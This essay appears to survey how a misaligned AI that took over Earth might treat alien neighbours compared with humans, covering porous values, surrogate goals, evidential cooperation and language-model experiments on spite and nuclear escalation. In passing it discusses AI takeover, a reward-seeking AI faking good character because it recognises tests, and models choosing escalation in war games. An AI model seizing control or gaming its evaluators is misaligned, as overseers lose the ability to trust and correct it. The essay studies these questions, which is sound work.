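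But Carlsmith thinks humans also have a better tradition to draw on. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who fill their gardens and garages with paperclips. A liberal society would find them odd and leave them alone. Similarly, a powerful human who woke up among peaceful aliens who spent everything on paperclips and caused no suffering should probably leave most of what they had alone. Carlsmith wants humans to become agents whom aliens would have no reason to fear, but he is describing how humans should behave, and their record gives less support to the prediction that they will.

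This tolerance has exceptions. Carlsmith accepts that preventing torture, slavery or genocide can justify crossing a border, and a civilization with its own version of factory farming might qualify. In one of Soares's examples, the ants are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a younger species on a planet inside ant territory. He thinks humans should protect the Fuzzies by buying their safety rather than going to war, which would waste so much. Humans might go further if they met what he calls the Blight, which looks vaguely like life but clearly isn't sentient. They might keep some of it in museums and clean up the rest.

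By the Blight's own standards, if it has any, its retained value would then be close to zero, and humans would be responsible. Much depends on which neighbours humans would put in that category. Soares gives odds of two or three to one that few advanced alien species are sentient, though he thinks there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that his reasoning contains a huge mistake. He thinks humans might value unconscious aliens anyway, for their history and their strange cultures. Carlsmith also leans towards tolerating minds that are not conscious. He points out that aliens could likewise dismiss us for lacking some feature of their own minds that they thought essential. If humanity decided that only conscious minds counted, most of its neighbours might have only their weapons to protect them.

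An AI with an unlimited appetite for resources would threaten more neighbours than human crusades would, because it threatens any neighbour that owns matter, while crusades threaten only those that hurt someone or seem not to be conscious. But to be safe from crusades, a harmless civilization would have to convince human judges that it is conscious and hurts no one.

### Whose promises are easier to believe

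An AI with one written goal can let its neighbours inspect its design, although the design doesn't prove that nothing else is running. Humans could let them inspect their aligned AI's design too, but the neighbours would also need to know what humans might later ask it to do. Christiano's main argument for aligned AI is that it keeps humanity's options open while people work out what they want. This benefits humanity but makes signing a treaty with it riskier, because people may later reconsider the treaty.

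*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that civilizations should treat an AI well or badly according to how it treated the species that built it. If the other civilization followed such a rule and knew what had happened on Earth, an AI that had turned on humanity would start with a poor reputation. But the AI would control most of the evidence, and humans have also given others reason to distrust them by breaking many treaties.

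Tolerance can also attract allies. Carlsmith mentions the European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the Manhattan Project instead of for the Nazis. Where three civilizations meet, a human-led one with a reputation for tolerance might more easily find a partner against an aggressor. We can only guess whether a reputation could spread between species that far apart, and of all the traits, this is the one on which humanity and a misaligned AI are hardest to tell apart.

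### When power settles the matter

Carlsmith observes that in Yudkowsky's picture of the future, only hard power and ethics make a boundary hold. Where hard power already holds it, ethics makes little difference. Soares likewise expects peace between mature civilizations whatever either side values. In his example, murderous ants are good neighbours only because humans are well defended.

Strong defences would keep out a paperclip maximizer as well as humans, so the other civilization would lose a few percent of its value to defence whichever of them it met. Whether humans led the expansion from Earth would then matter to the other civilization only through trade, and a paperclip maximizer might be a better trading partner than humans who objected to that civilization's way of life.

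Values also matter little if the other civilization is much stronger than whoever comes from Earth, because it can protect itself and choose the terms. They matter most when Earth's side could take everything with almost no effort and only its own values would stop it. Who leads the expansion should therefore matter a great deal to a neighbour with a handful of galaxies, and very little to one with a million galaxies and a mature defence.

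Values could still matter between equally matched civilizations if a greedy or self-righteous one had sent out probes with demands that left no room for agreement, or if an attacker was spiteful enough, or sure enough of its moral views, to accept heavy losses.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the other civilization's retained value is 0.95 with a stable border, 0.5 after a war, 1.1 with a deal, and 0 if the stronger side absorbs it. The chances of each outcome depend on who leads the expansion and on whether war favours the defender.

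| Outcome | Retained value | AI leads, defence dominates | Humans lead, defence dominates | AI leads, defence weak | Humans lead, defence weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable border | 0.95 | 70% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| War | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Deal | 1.1 | 15% | 38% | 20% | 60% |
| Absorption | 0 | 5% | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| **Average retained value** | | **0.88** | **0.97** | **0.47** | **0.88** |

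The other civilization's outcome is better by 0.09 if humans lead instead of a misaligned AI and defence dominates, and by 0.41 if defence doesn't dominate. On these figures, the other civilization does as well with a misaligned AI when defence dominates as it does with humans when defence doesn't. If defence has an 80% chance of dominating, the other civilization's average outcome is 0.80 when the AI leads and 0.95 when humans lead. More than half of that gap comes from the 20% chance that defence doesn't dominate.

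Comparing each outcome with a stable border shows which guesses contribute most to the gap. War is 0.45 worse for the other civilization, absorption is 0.95 worse, and a deal is 0.15 better. When defence dominates, the gap is small, and war, absorption and deals each account for a fair part of it. When defence is weak, the gap is large, and absorption alone accounts for about 70% of it. If humans also absorbed their neighbours 40% of the time, and the extra 30 percentage points came out of the chance of a deal, the human average would fall from 0.88 to 0.55 and the gap would shrink to 0.08.

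The assumption that absorption leaves the loser with nothing is almost as important. In an earlier example, a civilization with diminishing returns kept 0.92 of its value after losing nine of its ten galaxies. If the victor, human or AI, always left that much, the averages with weak defence would be 0.83 and 0.97. The value of a deal hardly matters. Lowering it from 1.1 to 0.99, to represent a border treaty without trade, narrows the larger gap only from 0.41 to 0.37.

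The example assumes that humans are the more peaceful neighbours, which might be wrong if they wage moral crusades. When defence dominates, a rise in the chance of a human war from 5% to just over 19%, at the expense of deals, would be enough to make the AI the better neighbour. When defence is weak, the AI would match humans only if they absorbed the other civilization nearly half the time. That figure may seem realistic to anyone who expects humans to behave as colonial powers did on Earth when victory is easy.

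### Judging by human standards

Retained value measures what the other civilization wants, which may differ from what humans want. Let *h* be the worth, by human standards, of a galaxy used by the other civilization, as a fraction of its worth if humans used it. An *h* of 0.5 means the galaxy is half as good as it would be under humans, and a negative *h* means it would be better empty.

By this measure, absorption by humans is no longer a total loss, because each captured galaxy becomes human and counts as 1. The table below covers only the territory the other civilization held at contact, and it counts galaxies absorbed by the AI as worthless, whatever the AI does with them. The table uses the same invented probabilities for weak defence and assumes that, in outcomes other than absorption, human-judged value rises and falls with retained value.

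| Worth of the other civilization's galaxies (*h*) | AI leads | Humans lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 | −0.34 |

If the other civilization does nothing humans care about, humans lose nothing when the AI ruins it. If the value humans place on it is below about −0.24, the order reverses, and a human observer would prefer the AI to arrive instead of humanity, because the AI is more likely to stop what the civilization is doing. The reversal is partly a result of holding the chances fixed, since humans facing such a neighbour would probably fight harder than the example assumes.

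Soares guesses that *h* is usually positive but well below 1. He ranks a future that humans control far above one that evolved aliens control, and ranks that far above one that a misaligned AI controls. Evolution shaped aliens too, so they are more likely than an AI to care about something we would recognize. If he is right, most of what humans could lose is in Earth's own territory. With territories of equal size and *h* at 0.5, human leadership adds about 0.3 to the worth of the other civilization's territory and 1 to the worth of Earth's, ignoring any war damage there.

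Christiano and Barnett question whether the AI's galaxies would be worth nothing. Christiano says people often confuse whether an AI can have a good or bad life with whether what it does with the universe is good. He warns that people will easily sympathize with an AI that looks appealing, but a future it controlled might resemble an automated PepsiCo spreading across space in pursuit of something like profit more than the work of our children. Still, when asked for a number, he guesses that a misaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the value humanity lost by building it, and says more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%.

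His most favourable case is a civilization that evolved inside a computer simulation much as humans evolved on Earth. We have no strong reason to think such minds would be worse than humans, so handing them the universe might be better than running a serious risk of extinction. Soares doubts that any shortcut would work. He thinks that rewarding AIs for surviving and multiplying in a pen, for instance, would copy too little of what made evolved creatures kind.

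Barnett goes further than Christiano and finds it unclear whether aligned AI would lead to a better universe than misaligned AI, for a utilitarian who counts all satisfied minds equally. He argues that few humans are utilitarians, that most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families, and that AIs might enjoy reaching their goals as much as a person enjoys a new watch. He thinks consciousness probably comes with sophisticated minds, since octopuses and humans seem to have evolved it separately from an ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. Soares believes consciousness depends on quirks of human evolution, and is about 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. The value of the AI's side of the border depends largely on whether the minds there are conscious, and nobody knows how to settle that question.

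The AI's expansion also keeps out civilizations that would have settled the same space later. *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) considers the possibility that other civilizations would eventually take most of what humanity left unused and do about as much good with it. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* treats the first part as 84% correct and the second as 90%, or about 75% together. On those numbers, a misaligned AI that spreads is far worse than a disaster that only ends humanity, because the AI fills space that others would have used almost as well as we would. The figures are guesses, and the conclusion weakens if Barnett is right about what the AI would do with that space.

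The other civilization might be a misaligned AI that displaced its makers. Humans would then have little reason to care about its losses unless they valued its experiences or its goals. Whether that AI would be better off meeting humans or the AI from Earth depends on whether the two AIs want the same thing. Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all alignment failures, on any planet, push AIs' goals in the same direction. If both AIs want the same kind of paperclip and don't care who makes it, the loser gets what it wanted even if it is absorbed, and it would be worse off meeting humans. If their goals compete, Bostrom thinks existing AIs may prefer that humanity solve alignment, since humans are easier to satisfy.

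In the invented example, suppose retained value is 1 whenever the AI from Earth and the civilization it meets share a goal. The AI would then be a better neighbour than humanity on average only if it shared its goal with more than 71% of the civilizations it might meet, or 77% if defence is weak. Soares's wild guess is that a third of advanced species lose control to their own AI. Even if all those AIs had the same goal as the one from Earth, most neighbours would still do better with humans.

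## Whether anything done now could change how a misaligned AI treats other civilizations

Most work on AI safety aims to keep AIs under human control. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden considers what developers could still achieve if that work failed. A misaligned AI might treat other civilizations better or worse depending on traits it picked up in training. Some of those traits may be easier to influence than its loyalty to humans. Human values are complicated, and an AI that lets humans correct it may be hard to build because nearly any goal gives it a reason to resist. Lack of spite is a much simpler property, and many AIs might have it by default.

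### Which traits would help

Finnveden would like a misaligned AI to have no spiteful preferences, which make war more likely, and to have diminishing returns to resources, which leave it with less to gain from conquest. Finnveden would also like it to have "porous" values, which others can satisfy while giving up little, and a decision theory that favours cooperation. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* adds that developers should avoid values that rule out compromise and try to keep an AI from making bad decisions early on, such as committing to its demands too soon. Early decisions are easier to influence because they are closer in time, and they may matter most at a distant frontier because probes carry the policy they left Earth with.

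Chi Nguyen, in a related list, suggests making AIs less *fussy*, meaning easier to satisfy. But fussiness can mean several things, which sometimes conflict. An AI that cares only about its own surroundings doesn't mind what a neighbour does with distant galaxies, but for the same reason the neighbour has little to offer it. Nguyen also mentions having something to lose. An AI that already has most of what it wants should be more careful about starting a war than one that has little.

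Nguyen would also test AIs for the worst personality traits and select against them. Human ideas of justice are one possible source of spite, because many people want wrongdoers to suffer even when the punishment achieves nothing else. GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for a resurrected Hitler, though Nguyen admits to cherry-picking this example.

### A goal that neighbours can satisfy cheaply

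Bostrom (2014) introduced the idea of porous values in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. A porous goal covers a large region but takes up almost no room in it. In Bostrom's example, an AI wants every region of the universe to contain a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't put cookies in places it will never reach, but whoever lives there can make one with very few resources. The AI therefore has a reason to do something for them in return.

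Bostrom suggests adding such a goal to whatever else the AI wants. Leaving out a tiny correction term, its utility would be

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂)

where *U*₁ might be the number of paperclips, *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie, and γ sets how much cookies matter. Let γ be 0.1 and let the AI control 100 billion galaxies. If another 1% of alien AIs made cookies, *U* would rise by 0.1%, so the AI would give up as many as 100 million galaxies to bring that about. (Bostrom says a billion, which would require a γ of 1.)

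Bostrom hoped that kind aliens would use this bargaining power to help humanity. Even if aliens captured only 1% of the gain, only 1% of them cared about humans, and that concern had only 1% of the influence on their decisions, the AI would still set aside 100 galaxies for us. Bostrom was thinking of AIs too far apart to communicate, which would have to guess what a cookie was and predict each other's behaviour, whereas a neighbour at a frontier could ask.

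A small civilization might then be able to protect itself by offering the AI a file, its cookie. If the civilization were one of a hundred that the AI took into account, an AI that held a million galaxies would give up to 1,000 of them for the cookie. A neighbour with only ten galaxies could therefore offer its cookie on condition that the AI left those ten alone.

However, the AI might take nine of the galaxies and demand a cookie from the survivors in the tenth. To prevent that, its goal would have to exclude cookies made under threat, which is hard to define. A civilization might also split itself into many AIs to count more than once, so Bostrom would count only those that arose independently. If the AI averaged over a vast number of regions, most of them empty, one cookie would be worth almost nothing.

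Bostrom's proposal depends on someone being able to write a formula into an AI's goals. Developers today shape AIs mainly by training them, and nobody knows how to train an AI to have such an exact goal.

### Threats that hurt nobody

A *surrogate goal* is a harmless thing that an agent cares about so that others will threaten that thing instead of something that matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. If Bob's AI cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

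The same could work between civilizations. Suppose the AI from Earth threatens to ruin 100 border galaxies unless the other civilization gives up a disputed cluster. If the other civilization refuses such threats 30% of the time, it loses an average of 30 galaxies per threat. With a surrogate goal, it would care as much about the AI throwing away the fuel for the attack as about losing the galaxies, so the AI could threaten to do that instead. The AI would still get the cluster 70% of the time, but no galaxies would be ruined.

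Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied the idea in simple games. It is attractive because the two sides don't have to agree on what is fair or who is stronger.

In the frontier example, the other civilization needs the surrogate goal, and nobody on Earth can give it one. Developers might, however, influence whether the AI accepts that goal and directs its threats at it. Nguyen makes a similar point about uncontrolled AIs. The AI would also have to believe that its neighbour really cared about the surrogate. Surrogate goals offer no protection against an AI that wants the galaxies themselves, since burning its own fuel wouldn't get it any galaxies.

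Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Simply explaining the goal to the model worked poorly. Two other approaches did much better:

- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. The researchers used GPT-3.5, by now an old model.
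- A three-step method, in which the model looks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and plain instructions both caused serious ones in some tests. But the three-step method relies on software outside the model, which an AI that had escaped human control could stop using. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effects seem more likely to survive a takeover, but it is also more likely to make the AI care about burned money when nobody is making threats.

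### How much distant civilizations should count

Finnveden argues that an unusual kind of cooperation gives people who care only a little about alien goals a reason to care more. Without that reason, they might think none of this is worth the effort.

Imagine two copies of one program in separate rooms. Each can keep $1 or give $3 to the other, and neither can affect what the other does. Under *causal decision theory*, each copy keeps the dollar, because giving won't cause the other to give. Under *evidential decision theory*, each copy chooses whichever action would be the best news. It therefore gives, because both copies reason alike and deciding to give means it will almost certainly receive $3.

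*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Oesterheld introduced in 2017, extends this reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilizations that think about such questions much as we do. If we decide to help civilizations with other goals, that is evidence that the civilizations that think like us make similar decisions, some of which help us. An AI that reasoned this way might have reason to treat other civilizations better, including ones it would never meet.

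Finnveden calculates how much more we humans should value benefits to other civilizations if we accept ECL. The choice is between benefiting our own values by *x* units and benefiting the values of a random distant civilization by 1 unit. The average overlap between our values and those of other civilizations is *f*, so an *f* of 0.2 means we care a fifth as much about a benefit to them as about the same benefit to us. Without ECL, we should help them whenever *x* is less than *f*.

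With ECL, we also have to consider what our choice suggests about everyone else's. Let *v*ᵢ be our overlap with civilization *i*, and *c*ᵢ the extra probability that it chooses as we do if we make a given choice. If everyone helps themselves, we value the result at *x* times the sum of *c*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. If everyone helps a random civilization, we value it at *f* times the sum of *c*ᵢ. Comparing the two shows that ECL multiplies the value of helping others by

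1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*)(*b*/*a*)

Here *a* is the average correlation between our choices and those of civilizations that share our values, and *b* is the average correlation between our choices and those of civilizations that don't.

To estimate *f*, Finnveden gives a one-third chance that our values are simple, such as a wish for pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would then share them. In the other two thirds of cases, our values are complicated and we care 10% as much about benefits to aliens as about benefits to ourselves. Together these give an *f* of about 18%. Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and picks one third. The multiplier is then about 2.5, so a benefit to another civilization counts 45% as much as one to us, up from 18%.

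Finnveden calls these inputs wild guesses and expects that more thought would put the multiplier somewhere between 1.5 and 10. Nobody has observed an alien civilization's values, and we don't know our own well enough to say how simple they are. The same formula gives about 1.7 if our values are simple and 4 if they are complicated. The correlations are even harder to estimate. A commenter points out that one source Finnveden cites supports only correlation with agents who aren't exact copies of us, and such agents might still share our values. If our choices gave us no evidence about agents with different values, *b* would be zero and the multiplier would be 1.

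Including distant misaligned AIs would at most double the result, because Finnveden expects them to be about as numerous as evolved civilizations but less likely to reason as we do. People who reject evidential decision theory have no reason to use the multiplier. Finnveden also deliberately leaves out how much good the work would do before the multiplier is applied.

### What experiments show

No experiment can test how an AI would treat another civilization, but researchers have studied related behaviour in language models. The experiments closest to a test of spite let models give up something of their own to punish someone. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models played a bystander who watched one player divide 30 points with another. The bystander had 10 points and could spend up to 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. According to the study, the models put emotion ahead of the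 points they had to spend when enforcing fairness.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar game. A model gives its partner 50 points, gets nothing back, and can then give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. Even a mildly spiteful model would make that trade, because it needs to value each point the partner loses at only a fifth of a point of its own. But a model that makes the trade may be enforcing a norm of fairness, which could be useful for keeping treaties. To detect spite, researchers would have to offer the same trade when the partner had been generous.

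Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns, none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

Such behaviour would be alarming in a probe at the frontier, but it depended heavily on the rules. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. The games also had winners and losers, so trying to win may have been a reasonable reading of the task.

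A larger study by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, suggests such tendencies aren't very stable. They collected about 380,000 responses from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country the model advised and sometimes adding sentences about the threat. In crises that could escalate, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses. But when they asked the models the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

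A model's attitude to conflict is hard to determine if its answer often changes when someone repeats the question. An AI able to take over Earth would probably be more consistent, but we can't tell from these results which attitude it would settle on.

### Which traits training spreads

Developers could influence an AI's character more reliably if they knew why training makes some traits more common. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries various responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Traits that happen to go along with reward can then spread even though nobody meant to reward them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off a model's responses,

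Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *z*)

*T* is the average level of the trait, *z* is how strongly a given response shows it, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that response's probability. The covariance is positive when responses that show the trait tend to become more likely.

For example, if 10% of a model's responses are spiteful and one training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, the spiteful share rises to 12%. If spiteful responses kept the same relative advantage over other responses, their share would reach 87% after 20 steps. Training that rewards a model for doing better than others could give spite such an advantage.

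Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to defer to the user and followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar effects. A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but some behaviours became far more or less common during training. Predictions were better when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with how much the reward favoured it. An equation for the reward itself, fitted on one training run, gave predictions that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Developers who want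 an AI without spite would therefore need to start with a model that has little of it and avoid training that rewards it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research in December 2026, presents a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, meaning that it works out what earns reward and does that.

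An AI that mainly seeks reward could pass every test for spite because it knows what the graders want, so its results would be little evidence of how it would behave once no one was grading it. The evidence that training produces such AIs is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of an OpenAI model sided more with their grader after more reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect.

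Results on other unwanted traits are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. If someone built a good test for spite, similar agents could probably use it to reduce spite in today's models. But a method that works on a model a few times larger may fail on an AI capable of taking over a planet.

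### Whether the traits would last

Finnveden worries in the Forethought article that fine-tuning may produce only a shallow change. Developers can't test how an AI would behave if it controlled a galaxy, so they would have to train it on ordinary situations and hope that its behavior carried over. Finnveden therefore prefers to study which broad choices, such as the initial training data, tend to produce AIs with good traits. Developers could also train several models under different conditions and release the one that did best on tests of character. Finnveden calls this a hail-mary effort, partly because the models might recognize the tests and fake good character.

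A trait that survives training could still be lost when the AI modifies itself or designs its successors. The AI will probably preserve its main goals, because a successor with different goals wouldn't pursue them. It has less reason to preserve a habit that isn't part of those goals. If developers train an AI to compromise but it comes to see compromise as an obstacle to its goals, it may drop the habit before it expands into space. Lack of spite should last better, because an AI that doesn't care whether others suffer gains nothing by becoming cruel.

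Surrogate goals might last because they help protect an agent against threats, which gives it some reason to pass them on to its successors. Finnveden suggests testing whether language models try to keep a surrogate goal when they modify themselves or design future systems.

The AI's values may also drift during the hundreds of millions of years before contact, and developers on Earth can do little about that. But if the AI fixes its policy towards other civilizations early and copies it accurately, the effects of training may only need to last until the first probes leave, perhaps a few years or decades after the takeover. If the probes keep learning and revising their goals on the way, training is unlikely to affect how they treat any civilization they meet.

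### Changes that might do harm

Even a trait that developers could reliably instil might make things worse. An AI with diminishing returns to resources is easier to threaten, because it would rather give up some galaxies than risk losing everything. An aggressive neighbour could extort galaxies from it and use them against others. Making an AI unwilling to punish anyone would prevent spite, but it would also stop the AI from punishing a neighbour that broke a treaty.

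Partly succeeding at giving an AI human values could be worse than failing. Nguyen describes an AI that understands human values well but is told never to do anything humanity would approve of, because someone wrote "approve" instead of "disapprove". Such an AI could do far more harm than a paperclip maximizer. OpenAI once made this kind of error while fine-tuning GPT-2, though developers would probably notice such an obvious fault in a powerful AI before releasing it.

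ECL makes the effects even harder to judge. Finnveden suggests in *Implications of ECL* that it might give us reason to care about the goals of distant misaligned AIs, and thus to help the AI from Earth achieve its goals. Finnveden calls this topic "very gnarly" and finds it difficult to tell which changes would do more good than harm. Learning about it too early could also be dangerous, because some agents lose the ability to cooperate once they know too much about what others will do, just as two people can agree to share their losses only while neither knows who will lose.

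Removing spite seems the safest of these changes because it requires no view about decision theory and makes conflict less likely with nearly any neighbour. The arguments for giving an AI porous values or an unusual decision theory are much longer, and an error at any step could mean the change has the opposite of its intended effect.

### Effort taken from alignment

People who work on how a misaligned AI would treat other civilizations have less time to work on preventing a takeover. Finnveden considers all these approaches much worse than successful alignment, and doesn't think evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) makes alignment work much less valuable. Nguyen's best guess is also that influencing uncontrolled AIs matters less than keeping control, though that guess has changed often.

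A rough way to judge whether the work is worthwhile is to compare it with lowering the chance of a takeover. We assume a 30% chance of a takeover and a neighbour with as much territory as Earth's expansion. Earth's territory is worth 1 if humans control it and 0 if the AI does, and better traits in the AI would raise the neighbour's retained value by 0.05 after a takeover. If a benefit to the neighbour counts for 18% as much as one to us, the work is worth as much as lowering the chance of a takeover by about 0.3 percentage points, or about 0.7 points with Finnveden's multiplier.

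All these numbers are invented, and the comparison ignores what the neighbour would gain from a human-led expansion. Still, they suggest that alignment should receive most of the effort unless an AI's traits are much easier to change than the chance of a takeover. The traits might be much easier to change, at least at first, because so few people have worked on them. Some work on these traits also serves both purposes, since an AI without spite would be safer for humans.

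### Warning the neighbours

Another proposal is to warn other civilizations by radio that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and that they should not run any program it sends. A warning sent to Andromeda today would arrive about 600,000 years before probes travelling at 0.8 of light speed. But if the AI took over a few years from now and started transmitting, the warning would arrive only a few years before a hostile message.

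Critics reply that a signal strong enough to reach distant listeners would take enormous energy, and that nobody knows where to aim it. They add that a mature civilization should know not to run strangers' programs, and that if humanity later built an aligned AI, the warning might make others distrust that AI too. Supporters of the warning hope mainly to influence the AI on Earth, which might be less eager to take over if it thought another civilization had been warned about it.
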